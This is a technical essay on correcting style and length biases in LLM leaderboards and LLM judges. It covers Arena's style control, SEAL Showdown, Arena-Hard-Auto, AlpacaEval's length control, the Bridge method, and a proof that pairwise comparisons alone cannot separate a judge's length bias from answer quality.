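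We can't decide which features belong in the regression just by checking how well it fits. LMSYS suggests that the regression could also include words associated with refusals. Those words would probably help to predict votes, because people dislike being refused, but a refusal is hardly a matter of style. LMSYS concedes that the definition of a confounder is "to some extent up to our interpretation". It uses "confounder" for features that the model itself produces, which are mediators in the sense explained earlier. Anyone who prefers another set of features can try it with LMArena's public software package, *Arena-Rank*, which includes an example of the style-controlled ranking.

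### Tone and emoji

By 2025, the site's operators had noticed that new models were more emotionally expressive than older ones. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 post by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answers to the regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified each model's tone in a conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. Its instructions were to ignore the user's messages and the subject, so a friendly explanation of a disease could count as positive.

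| Feature | With length and formatting | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.238 | – |
| Headers | 0.029 | – |
| Lists | 0.020 | – |
| Bold | 0.014 | – |
| Emoji | −0.004 | −0.005 |
| Very positive | 0.029 | 0.042 |
| Positive | 0.015 | 0.026 |
| Neutral | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | −0.003 | 0.001 |

Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 or less for each formatting feature. Voters favored a cheerful tone over a neutral one, but emoji had almost no effect once the regression included tone. The coefficients for positive and neutral answers shrank by about a third or more when the regression also included length and formatting, so cheerful answers must have tended to be longer or more heavily formatted. Mistakes by the classifier could make all the tone coefficients too small.

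Grok-3 and the experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had customized for human preference, fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The comparison applies all the controls together, so length and formatting may account for much of these changes.

Tone appears to have a larger effect in simple win rates. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. But these percentages don't account for which models wrote the answers or how long the answers were. If newer models are both better and more cheerful, cheerful answers would win more often even if voters didn't care about tone.

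Very negative answers are an exception, beating negative ones 65% of the time and neutral ones 54% of the time. Chen and colleagues think this is because users sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them for fun, and prefer the one that does. A harsh tone is part of doing that task well, though it would be a fault in most other conversations. A regression that gives each tone one coefficient for all prompts can't capture this difference, because it averages over both cases.

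### Loading time in SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that collects votes during ordinary conversations. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the software occasionally offers a second, anonymous answer from another model to compare. The regression includes an indicator for the model already in the conversation, in case that gives it an advantage, along with differences in length, Markdown formatting and loading time. Unlike Arena, it uses the plain difference in tokens, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same for short and long answers.

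When the answer on the left was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other, it won only 20% of the time. When it was 2,000 tokens longer, it won 67% of the time. Voters also preferred heavier formatting and, more surprisingly, slower answers. These are the ranks of six models with each control alone and with all three:

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Markdown | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
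| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

After the corrections, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost first place to GPT-5 Chat, mainly because the Gemini models wrote the longest answers. OpenAI's o3 gained four places when Scale AI controlled for Markdown alone, but the other two controls canceled the gain. The o3 API often returned plain text, which looked poor next to a competitor's formatted answer. This is one of the better arguments for a formatting control, because the missing Markdown had more to do with how Scale AI connected to the model than with what o3 could write.

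The loading-time control is harder to defend. Scale AI suspects that users take a long wait as a sign of careful thought. But thinking models spend the extra time reasoning through the problem before they answer, and Claude's thinking versions won more often than its standard versions on difficult prompts. If reasoning both improves an answer and delays it, the regression may treat some of the improvement as an effect of the delay. This could partly explain why Claude Opus 4.1 (Thinking) fell from second place to seventh.

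### Features that improve both style and substance

LMSYS gives a similar example for length. An answer to a reasoning question may be longer because it includes a worked explanation, which can also make it more accurate and useful. If the longer answer wins, the regression has no data on whether the explanation was the reason.

Some invented numbers show what follows. Suppose that one unit of padding raises an answer's strength by 0.10 and one unit of worked explanation raises it by 0.40. If half of the variation in length across the site comes from each, the shared length coefficient will be about 0.25. Now compare three models that are otherwise equal:

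| Model | Gain from extra text | Style correction | Net effect in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |
| One unit of explanation | 0.40 | −0.25 | +26 |
| One unit of padding | 0.10 | −0.25 | −26 |

The model that explains its reasoning gained 69 points by doing so, but keeps only 26 of them after the correction. The padded model loses the 17 points it didn't deserve and another 26, which puts it below the concise model even though their answers have the same substance.

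Adding a covariate for worked explanations would separate them from padding, but it would also remove the entire benefit of explaining from the score unless the operators added it back. They would have to decide that explanations are substance and padding is style, and then find a way to tell the two apart automatically.

LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is "still observational" and that length may correlate with quality in ways the covariates miss. Chen and colleagues give the same caveat for tone, and Scale AI gives it for all its style features. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials. In such a trial, the site could show some voters an answer with its original formatting and others the same answer as plain text. Any difference in the votes would then come from the formatting.

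### Style control for an LLM judge

Arena-Hard-Auto, an automatic benchmark built from difficult Arena prompts, applies style control to an LLM judge's verdicts. GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's 500 answers with those of an older GPT-4, once in each order, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. Li and colleagues then fit the Arena regression to these verdicts, using the same relative differences but measuring headers, bold text and lists per token. A long answer with many headers and a short one with few can therefore count as equally formatted.

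They compared the resulting ranking of 20 models with a style-controlled Arena ranking for difficult English prompts. Style control raised the Spearman correlation from 0.949 to 0.986 and the Kendall correlation from 0.853 to 0.937, which means that the number of reversed pairs fell from 14 to 6 out of 190. But part of the gain comes from comparing like with like:

| Arena-Hard-Auto verdicts | Human votes | Spearman | Kendall | Reversed pairs |
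|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | Unadjusted | 0.967 | 0.874 | 12 |
| Unadjusted | Style-controlled | 0.949 | 0.853 | 14 |
| Style-controlled | Style-controlled | 0.986 | 0.937 | 6 |

The judge and the voters already agreed fairly well without style control on either side. Adding style control reduced the number of model pairs they ranked in opposite order from 12 to 6. This suggests that they agree more on substance than on style, though with 20 models the evidence is limited.

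Li and colleagues also tried to raise scores by changing only the instructions to a model. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B:

| Instruction | Average tokens | Score without style control | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Never use Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |
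| Be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |

Asking for detail raised the score by nine points without style control and lowered it by two with style control. For Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo too, no instruction beat the model's usual answers under style control. Li and colleagues conclude that developers can't game the corrected score by manipulating length or Markdown, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that asking a model for more of either doesn't raise that score.

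The Markdown result may be an overcorrection. The instruction barely changed the length or the raw score, yet the corrected score fell by nearly seven points. The extra headers and bold text may have made the answers worse, while the judge's bias toward formatting kept the raw score from falling. Or the formatting may have had little effect on the judge in this case, and the shared coefficients lowered the score to remove an advantage the model never had.

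Across all models, style control reduced the Pearson correlation between average answer length and score from 0.36 to 0.19. Aiming for zero would be a mistake, because better models' answers may be longer for good reasons.

### Arena's settings in late 2026

Arena appears to use style control by default for text. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* doesn't say so outright, but in August 2025 it announced an exception for the search leaderboard, which would default to "ordinary Bradley-Terry" because style affected votes on search answers differently. Entries up to October 26, 2026, mention no reversal. In the bug report *Text style control is out of sync*, andreferretti pointed out that a model in the site's top ten was missing from the style-controlled data. A maintainer added it, which also suggests that the site's ranking should match that data. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document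 rankings both with and without style control.

In May 2026, Arena added covariates for two other kinds of bias. It had begun turning a tenth of its one-on-one chats, partway through, into battles between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these battles favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier turns. The regression for the text, vision, search and document rankings now estimates and removes both effects.

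## Is a preference for longer answers always an error?

A preference for longer answers is not always an error, because a longer answer may contain more of what the reader wants. Whether an LLM judge is wrong to prefer it depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure, and a correction that suits one purpose can make the score worse for another.

### Three targets for a benchmark

A benchmark can measure the quality of answers at equal length, the preferences people express, or how useful an answer is after accounting for the time it takes to read. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate is meant to measure quality at equal length, while an unadjusted Arena ranking measures expressed preference.

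Suppose someone asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer. Model A answers yes in 40 words, with advice to cool the rice quickly, freeze it in portions, and reheat it until it steams. Model B gives the same advice in a 240-word answer that also explains how bacteria grow in warm rice and compares containers. Both answers are accurate, and the two models would do equally well if their answers were the same length. Of 100 voters, 60 choose B's answer.

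A typical reader would give up 60 seconds for A's advice and 75 seconds for B's fuller version. At 240 words a minute, A's answer takes 10 seconds to read and B's takes 60. If we subtract reading time, A's answer is worth 50 seconds to the reader and B's only 15.

| Target | Result | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at equal length | Equally good | Tie |
| Expressed preference | 60% choose B | B |
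| Usefulness after reading time | 50 seconds for A, 15 for B | A |

A nervous first-time cook might value the details more, which would change the last row. Length control doesn't measure usefulness after accounting for reading time either. It removes the reward for extra words but doesn't penalize the time it takes to read them.

Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) point out in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* that a fair judge should ignore a writer's gender or race, but can legitimately consider wordiness when choosing between answers.

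Some preferences for longer answers are errors no matter what the score is meant to measure. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4 preferred long wrong answers to short correct ones.

### Desirability and information mass

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the length that judges reward from the length that they don't. They split the quality of an answer, as the judge sees it, into two parts:

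$$Q \propto D + H$$

Desirability, $D$, covers properties that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer given the instruction, which the researchers estimate with conditional entropy. They argue that length raises the win rate mainly because longer answers contain more information.

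To test this, they asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer AlpacaEval's instructions in different ways and compared the results with its usual answers. GPT-4 Turbo was also the judge. The paper's first version, *Rethinking LLM-based Preference Evaluation* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024), gives these results:

| Version of the answer | Win rate against usual answers | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 65.8% | 0.59 |
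| Logical | 53.9% | 0.57 |
| Usual | 50.0% | 0.57 |
| Concise | 16.0% | 0.48 |
| Biased | 13.9% | 0.58 |
| Usual answer pasted three times | 12.7% | 0.57 |
| Full of unrelated details | 11.9% | 0.58 |
| Toxic | 4.6% | 0.59 |
| Illogical | 3.5% | 0.59 |

The pasted answers are the strongest evidence that the judge doesn't reward length by itself. They are three times as long as the originals and contain the same information, yet they lost 87% of the time. The judge also rejected answers full of irrelevant details, which the researchers had kept close to the usual length.

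*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates filler from content more directly. One test compares an answer with a version lengthened mostly with filler, so a judge that measures quality should prefer the original or call a tie. Another compares a complete answer with a truncated one, where the longer answer is better. All five judges could recognize completeness in the second test. Claude Sonnet 4 came closest to judging quality independently of length. It leaned slightly against the padded version, with a score of −0.12, and picked the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time, which shows that a judge can reward completeness without rewarding padding.

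Hu and colleagues' experiments support the general idea better than they support the formula. The formula multiplies desirability and information mass in the first version of the paper, but adds them in the later one. With multiplication, extra information doesn't raise the quality of an answer with no desirability, while with addition, enough information could make up for it. The experiments don't test which version is right. Entropy is also a crude measure of useful information, since illogical and toxic answers scored as high on it as detailed ones. And because the formula defines quality by the judge's preference, it can't be used to determine whether the judge is right to prefer answers with more information.

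### References of similar length

Hu and colleagues' alternative to the length-controlled win rate, AdapAlpaca, changes the comparison instead of correcting its result. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer all 805 instructions five times, once in each 200-word range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares each answer with the reference from the same range, so the reference for a 512-word answer has 400 to 600 words.

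In one of their examples, a model was asked to decide whether a tweet was offensive and wrote more than 500 words. GPT-4 Turbo preferred this essay to AlpacaEval's shorter baseline answer, while people preferred the baseline. When the essay was compared with a reference answer of about the same length, both GPT-4 Turbo and the people preferred the reference.

Matching lengths avoids the regression's main weakness, because the judge sees actual pairs of similar length and nobody has to extrapolate. But it has problems of its own:

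- The ranges are wide. References in the shortest range average 146 words, so a 50-word answer still meets one about three times as long.
- A word limit can change the quality of a reference. When the researchers compared their references with AlpacaEval's usual baseline, the win rate rose from 20.7% for the shortest range to 71.2% for 600–800 words, then fell to 67.0% for 800–1,000.
- A model that writes 900 words in reply to a simple question meets a reference that is just as bloated, so it loses nothing for wasting the reader's time.

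The researchers used AdapAlpaca to study direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model from 184 to 267 words. It raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. Most of the improvement remained when the reference answers were similar in length to the model's.

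They also asked 25 people who work with language models to judge the same pairs, five for each part of the data. These are the win rates for GPT-4 Turbo's answers, in percent. "Enhanced" answers come from a prompt that asks for detail, relevance and logic together.

| Answers | People, usual baseline | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled | People, matched length | Judge, matched length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
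| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| Enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |

The length-controlled win rates are much further from people's verdicts on the usual baseline than the raw win rates. The same is true for Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. Across the three models and three kinds of answer, the raw win rate differed from the human one by 3.9 points on average, and the length-controlled win rate differed by 13.6.

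Hu and colleagues take this as evidence of "inherent problems" with length control. But people's verdicts on the usual baseline include their own preference for length, which the length-controlled win rate is designed to remove. A fairer standard is how people voted when the lengths matched. By that standard, the length-controlled win rate did better than the raw win rate for all three kinds of GPT-4 Turbo answer, and for six of the nine combinations overall.

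The regression still made large errors. Qwen's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 31.0%, but people preferred them to references of similar length only 8.6% of the time. GPT-4 Turbo's enhanced answers had a length-controlled win rate of 49.4%, no better than the baseline, although people preferred them to references of similar length 58.9% of the time. The regression seems to have removed a real improvement in GPT-4 Turbo's answers along with the effect of length.

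### How Bridge compares judges with people

If the goal is to match the preferences people express, a correction should remove only the part of a judge's preference for length that people don't share. Maia Polo and colleagues designed Bridge to estimate how judges' preferences differ from people's on many features at once.

Bridge assumes that every pair of answers has an underlying human score, $Z^h$, which nobody observes directly. A positive score favors answer B and a negative one favors answer A. Two cutoffs, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, turn the score into the probabilities of the three possible votes:

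$$P(\text{A wins}) = \text{logistic}(\alpha_1 - Z^h)$$

$$P(\text{B wins}) = 1 - \text{logistic}(\alpha_2 - Z^h)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. With cutoffs of −0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 1, B wins 62% of the time, A wins 18%, and 20% of votes are ties. Statisticians call this ordinal logistic regression, because the outcomes have an order. The same method handles ratings from 1 to 5 by using more cutoffs.

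The judge has its own cutoffs, and its score follows the equation given earlier:

$$Z^l = \beta Z^h + \gamma^{\top} X$$

In a pairwise comparison, $X$ contains the differences between the two answers, B minus A. A positive length weight in $\gamma$ means the judge favors length more than people do, and a negative weight means it favors length less than they do.

The fit works in three steps:

1. The researchers find the judge's probability for each possible verdict. They read it directly from the GPT models' output. The other judges reason before they answer, so the researchers sample 50 verdicts and count them.
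2. They convert these probabilities into a judge score $Z^l$ for every pair.
3. They rearrange the equation to express the human score in terms of known quantities, and choose the weights and cutoffs that make the actual human votes most probable:

$$Z^h = \frac{Z^l - \gamma^{\top} X}{\beta}$$

Maia Polo and colleagues used two datasets. The first was a part of BigGen Bench with 695 prompts across 77 tasks and four answers to each prompt. People rated these answers on a five-level scale using detailed rubrics. The second was a set of 5,000 single-turn prompts from Chatbot Arena, with their votes. The researchers started with 47 features, including word count, sentiment and creativity ratings by GPT-4o mini, and merged those that were strongly correlated. "Length" combines the numbers of words, characters, sentences and distinct words. They adjusted the significance tests for the large number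 of features.

These are the weights for length on both datasets, and for the two other features with significant effects on Chatbot Arena:

| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Arena | Creativity and engagement, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene 1 Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
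| Prometheus 2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

Every length weight is negative and statistically significant, so all six judges rewarded length less than people did. GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's default judge, also had negative weights in an additional test (−0.49 and −0.90). The judges also gave less credit for creativity and more for bold text than Arena voters did.

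Suppose answer B is one standard deviation longer than answer A, and GPT-4.1 has no preference between them. If $\beta$ is 1 and the other features are equal, the value of −0.54 gives a human score of 0.54. Leaving ties aside, Bridge then predicts that 63% of people would choose the longer answer. It therefore corrects GPT-4.1 in favor of longer answers, whereas length control lowers a wordy model's score.

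The weights' sizes are hard to compare between judges because each judge has its own scale. GPT-4.1 nano's weights are three to four times as large as GPT-4.1's for all three Arena features, but this may only mean that nano's probabilities are more extreme or predict human votes less accurately.

On technical prompts alone, none of the differences between judges and people were significant, and Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that the gaps arise mainly on subjective topics. The estimates for length don't support this, since GPT-4.1's length weight was similar on technical prompts (−0.60) and the others (−0.55). The lack of significance probably reflects the smaller sample of technical prompts, which the researchers mention as a limitation.

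Bridge can also assign a bias to the wrong feature. In one check, the researchers told GPT-4o mini to give lower scores to answers with headers. The estimated weight for headers was −1.01, but the weight for lists was −3.06. The judge may have penalized lists too, or the regression may have been unable to separate the effect of headers from that of lists.

### When removing length widens the gap

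Bridge's results imply that removing all of a judge's preference for length could move its verdicts further from people's. Imagine two answers that are equally good apart from length, with B one standard deviation longer. People give length a weight of 1.0 and the judge gives it 0.6:

| Who decides | Weight of length | Chance of choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.0 | 73% |
| Judge | 0.6 | 65% |
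| Judge with length removed | 0.0 | 50% |

The correction almost triples the gap, from 8 percentage points to 23. It can also widen the gap when the judge gives length more weight than people do. If people's weight is 1 and the judge's is 1.5, the judge is 0.5 above people before the correction and 1 below them after it. Removing the whole effect of length brings the judge closer to people only if its weight is more than twice theirs.

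Polyrating estimates that each doubling of an answer's length adds 76 points to its rating from LLM judges and 39 to its rating from people, so the judges overstate the human preference for length by 37 points. Removing the effect of length altogether would make them understate it by 39. A correction meant to predict human votes would do better to remove only the excess.

### Do judges like length more than people do?

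Researchers disagree about whether LLM judges prefer longer answers more than people do. Polyrating's comparison can't settle this because its human and LLM judges evaluated different answers. An LLM judge's preference for length isn't enough evidence on its own either. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found that four judges chose the longer of two summaries about 74% of the time, but people often prefer longer summaries too.

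Saito and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people on the same pairs of conversations, from a public dataset called HH-RLHF. GPT-4 usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer conversation and disagreed much more often with those who had chosen the shorter one. Their measure of bias is the difference between the two error rates:

$$P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose shorter}) - P(\text{judge disagrees} \mid \text{people chose longer})$$

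It was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. *AudioJudge* (2025) points the same way. It tested models that judge spoken answers, using pairs from Chatbot Arena that people had rated as ties. When one answer was at least five tokens longer, every model tended to prefer it. (The best judge's ranking of models still had a correlation above 0.9 with the human one, because ties made up only about a fifth of the data and the bias didn't favor particular models.)

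Maia Polo and colleagues think their results differ from those of Dubois and colleagues because Bridge compares individual answers, while AlpacaEval's 0.98 correlation compares whole models. This could explain part of the conflict, because a few models trained to be wordy can distort a ranking even if the judge treats ordinary answers much as people do. But Saito and colleagues and *AudioJudge* also looked at individual pairs and found the opposite of Bridge.

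**Different datasets.** The HH-RLHF conversations come from older assistants, whose longer replies may have been less useful. But *AudioJudge* and Bridge both started from Arena answers, so the choice of dataset is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *AudioJudge* did turn those answers into speech, which changes the task because a listener can't skim.

Bridge and Saito et al. measure different preferences for length. Bridge estimates the effect of length while holding dozens of other features fixed, including ratings of conciseness. Among answers that seem equally concise, the longer one probably has more content, so people have a good reason to prefer it. Saito and colleagues held nothing else fixed, so their measure also covers padding.

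The prompts may also matter. Bridge instructed the open judges on Chatbot Arena to consider whether an answer was concise, which would lower their reward for length. But the GPT models received no such instruction and showed the same pattern.

**The direction of the comparison.** A further explanation is purely statistical. Suppose a judge and a group of people like length equally and agree on 80 of 100 pairs:

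| | Judge picks longer | Judge picks shorter |
|---|---|---|
| People pick longer | 60 | 10 |
| People pick shorter | 10 | 20 |

Both choose the longer answer 70 times. The judge disagrees with people in 10 of the 30 cases where they choose the shorter answer (33%) and in 10 of the 70 where they choose the longer one (14%). Saito and colleagues' measure would be 0.19, which looks like a bias toward length in the judge. Starting from the judge's choices instead makes people seem to prefer length more than the judge does, because they disagree with 33% of its votes for the shorter answer and 14% of its votes for the longer one.

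Saito and colleagues start from the human verdict, as does *AudioJudge* when it selects human ties. Bridge starts from the judge's score and uses length to help predict the human vote. Its use of probabilities removes the randomness of single verdicts, but the judge may still consistently miss something that people value. If longer answers tend to have more of it and no covariate measures it, Bridge will attribute people's preference for it to length. Maia Polo and colleagues acknowledge that omitted covariates can distort the estimates. Both studies could therefore be exaggerating a small difference, in opposite directions.

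Hu and colleagues' human study avoids this problem because it compares overall win rates without selecting pairs by anyone's verdict. It also uses AlpacaEval's own instructions and judge. These are the changes in win rate when a model gives detailed answers instead of concise ones:

| Model | Gain with people | Gain with GPT-4 Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.8 points | 49.9 points |
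| Llama 3 70B | 40.5 points | 39.7 points |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 36.3 points | 29.5 points |

People responded to the extra detail at least as strongly as the judge did. The study has only 25 participants, all from one profession, and reports no margins of error, so the small differences may be noise. It also provides little evidence about padding, because asking for detail adds content as well as words. But it is the most direct comparison of people with AlpacaEval's judge, and it shows no sign that the judge favors detailed answers much more than people do.

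### The case for comparing at equal length

Dubois and colleagues introduced length control because developers could game the leaderboard, so their argument doesn't require the judge to favor length more than people do on ordinary answers. Length can be a good predictor of what people like until developers start to optimize for it. After that, a judge that agrees with people on ordinary answers may not agree with them on answers written to score well.

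They also argue that a benchmark should reward content over style, and that its scores shouldn't depend much on the prompt. Users generally read a leaderboard as a comparison of models, not of models given particular length instructions. Anyone can ask a chatbot to be brief or thorough, so a difference that one extra sentence in the prompt can remove is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

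The argument that a preference for longer answers is an error is strongest when the extra length is padding and weakest when it is detail that people want. The enhanced prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate to 66.7% with people, nearly as high as the 70.2% with the judge, although Dubois and colleagues had expected people to be harder to game. If users like the fuller answers and most never change the default, a model that writes them has a real advantage, and a length-controlled score will understate that advantage.

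## Can comparisons alone separate a judge's bias from quality?

If every answer has its own unknown quality and one fixed length, no number of comparisons can show how much of a judge's preference is bias. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (July 2026), Xu and colleagues prove this for the Bradley–Terry model with a length covariate, the same kind of regression that AlpacaEval and Arena use. The proof applies to rankings of individual answers, such as when a developer asks a judge to find the best five of thirty candidates. A benchmark that observes many answers from each model may be able to separate bias from quality, but only with a further assumption.

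### The proof

Suppose a judge compares answers $i$ and $j$, and $i$ comes first in the prompt. The model gives the probability that the judge picks $i$ as

$$\text{logistic}\left(\theta_i - \theta_j + c\,(x_i - x_j) + \kappa\right)$$

where $\theta$ is an answer's quality, $x$ is its length, $c$ is the judge's reward for each unit of length, and $\kappa$ is its preference for the first position. Now choose any number $\delta$, raise each answer's quality by $\delta x$, and lower $c$ by $\delta$. The sum becomes

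$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) - (\theta_j + \delta x_j) + (c - \delta)(x_i - x_j) + \kappa$$

The $\delta$ terms cancel, which leaves the original sum. Every predicted verdict stays the same, so every value of $c$ fits the data equally well.

For example, suppose answer A is long ($x = 1$) and answer B is short ($x = 0$). With the effect of position removed, the judge picks A 73% of the time.

| Bias coefficient $c$ | Quality of A | Quality of B | Predicted chance for A | Chance for A at equal length |
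|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% | 50% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | 73% | 27% |

A is better than B in the first row, equal to it in the second and worse in the third, and we can't determine from the verdicts which row is right.

More answers don't help, because each one adds another unknown quality. Suppose a third answer, C, is also long and beats B 88% of the time. Its quality in the three rows is then 2, 1 and 0. In all three rows, C is one unit better than A, because the two have the same length and the bias cancels. Comparisons can therefore rank answers of the same length, but they can't show how far to move the long answers down relative to the short ones.

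Comparisons alone can separate out position bias, because an evaluator can swap the two answers. If A beats B 82% of the time in first position and 62% in second, the log-odds of A winning are about 1.5 and 0.5. Half the difference, 0.5, is the judge's preference for the first position, and the average, 1, is A's lead without that preference. *BayesJudge* (2026) includes a similar proof and points out that position bias can't be separated from the preference between answers if they are shown in only one order.

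Xu and colleagues also checked the theorem on real verdicts. They set $c$ to a range of values, refitted all the qualities each time, and recorded how probable the best fit made the verdicts. They report the differences between fits in nats, which are natural logarithms of probability ratios. A difference of one nat means that one fit makes the verdicts about 2.7 times as probable as another. The difference was 0.0000 nats in all 48 sets of answers, and it was still 0.0000 when they increased the number of comparisons from 240 to 6,320.

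Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics is old. Economists and psychometricians have long known that the effect of a fixed trait can't be separated out when a model also gives each person or test item its own free effect. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical literature, makes the same point about covariates that never change. Their effects can be absorbed into the competitors' strengths, so the model needs an extra constraint.

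### How a prior picks the answer

Software will still return a single bias coefficient for such data, because the fit usually includes a prior, an assumption about which values are likely before anyone looks at the verdicts. Here the prior is that the qualities and the bias coefficient are all probably close to zero. In practice it works like the L2 penalty in AlpacaEval's regression. The software chooses, among all the equally good fits, the one with the smallest total penalty:

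$$\hat{c} = \frac{\lambda N\,\text{Cov}(A, x)}{\lambda N\,\text{Var}(x) + 1/\tau^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, and $A = \theta + cx$ is an answer's apparent quality, which the comparisons determine up to a constant. The covariance measures how closely apparent quality rises with length. The penalty on quality has strength $\lambda$, and the penalty on the bias coefficient has strength $1/\tau^2$.

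Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 and $1/\tau^2$ to 0.1. For answers A and B, the formula then gives a coefficient of 0.5 / 0.6, or 0.83. The fit attributes five sixths of A's lead to length and predicts that A would win 54% of the time at equal length. With the same verdicts but a penalty on bias ten times stronger, the coefficient falls to 0.33 and the prediction rises to 66%.

With many answers and a weak penalty on bias, the prior attributes almost all of the lead that long answers share to length bias. Bias can explain that lead with one number, while quality needs a separate number for each answer. The formula approaches the slope of a straight line fitted to apparent quality against length, and the qualities that remain after subtracting that line are uncorrelated with length. In effect, the prior assumes that true quality and length are uncorrelated.

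Xu and colleagues tried choosing the strength of the penalty from the data and found no consistent improvement. The theorem implies that this approach can't solve the problem, because each penalty corresponds to a different assumption about quality and the verdicts fit all of these assumptions equally well.

*Uncertainty Quantification of MLE for Entity Ranking with Covariates* (Fan, Hou and Yu, 2022) states the same assumption explicitly. Its model gives each competitor an intrinsic score plus a part explained by its features, and requires the intrinsic scores to be uncorrelated with those features. For a basketball team, the features might include its ability to defend and to make three-point shots. The assumption doesn't affect a ranking based on the sum of the two parts, because comparisons determine the sum. But correcting a judge for bias means removing the part explained by the features,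 so the corrected ranking depends on how the assumption divides the sum.

### When the assumption helps and when it hurts

The assumption works well when length is unrelated to quality. To test how much correlation between the two is acceptable, Xu and colleagues simulated a biased judge and measured top-k recall, the share of the $k$ best answers that a ranking puts in its top $k$. As the correlation rose, the benefit of the correction shrank steadily, and eventually the correction lowered recall.

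The turning point ranged from a correlation of 0.22 to 0.60, depending on the setup. It was higher for more biased judges, because removing a large bias can make up for some lost quality. So a developer who doesn't know how biased a judge is can't use a fixed correlation as a cutoff. With a simulated judge that had no bias, the correction lowered recall from 0.86 to 0.79.

The results on existing datasets also went both ways:

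| Data | Measure | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | Recall of the best summaries | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar | Recall of the best two of seven answers | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| LLMBar, Neighbor | Agreement with people | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| LLMBar, Manual | Agreement with people | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LLMBar, Natural | Agreement with people | 0.94 | 0.93 |

In SummEval, people gave longer summaries higher scores, so correcting for word count removed some of the quality they had rewarded. In Nectar, the correction similarly moved the results away from the standard, a ranking by GPT-4. That ranking may itself be biased toward detail, so the change isn't necessarily a loss of quality.

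LLMBar contains 419 pairs of answers with human verdicts. In the Neighbor and Manual subsets, the worse answer has been made superficially attractive. GPT-4o mini chose the longer answer in 40% of the Neighbor pairs, while people chose it in 13%. In the Natural subset, the rates were almost equal, at 55% and 56%, and the correction changed little.

However, the gains on LLMBar relied on human labels, which supplied the information that, by the theorem, comparisons alone lack. Xu and colleagues trained a regression to predict the human verdicts from the judge's score and the differences in length and formatting, then tested it on held-out pairs.

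The corrected judge's 86% agreement with people is also no better than a simple length rule would achieve. People chose the longer answer in only 13% of the Neighbor pairs, so always picking the shorter one would match their choice about 87% of the time. The improvement may reflect little more than a preference for short answers, which usually win in this subset.

### An experiment with fifteen judges

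To test the correction where the assumption holds, Xu and colleagues built answers whose quality they knew. Each answer was an overview of the Moon made of six statements from a bank of 12 true and 12 false ones. Its quality was the number of true statements minus the number of false ones. In about half the answers, an authoritative-sounding clause that added no facts followed each statement. The researchers assigned these clauses so that their presence had almost no correlation with quality.

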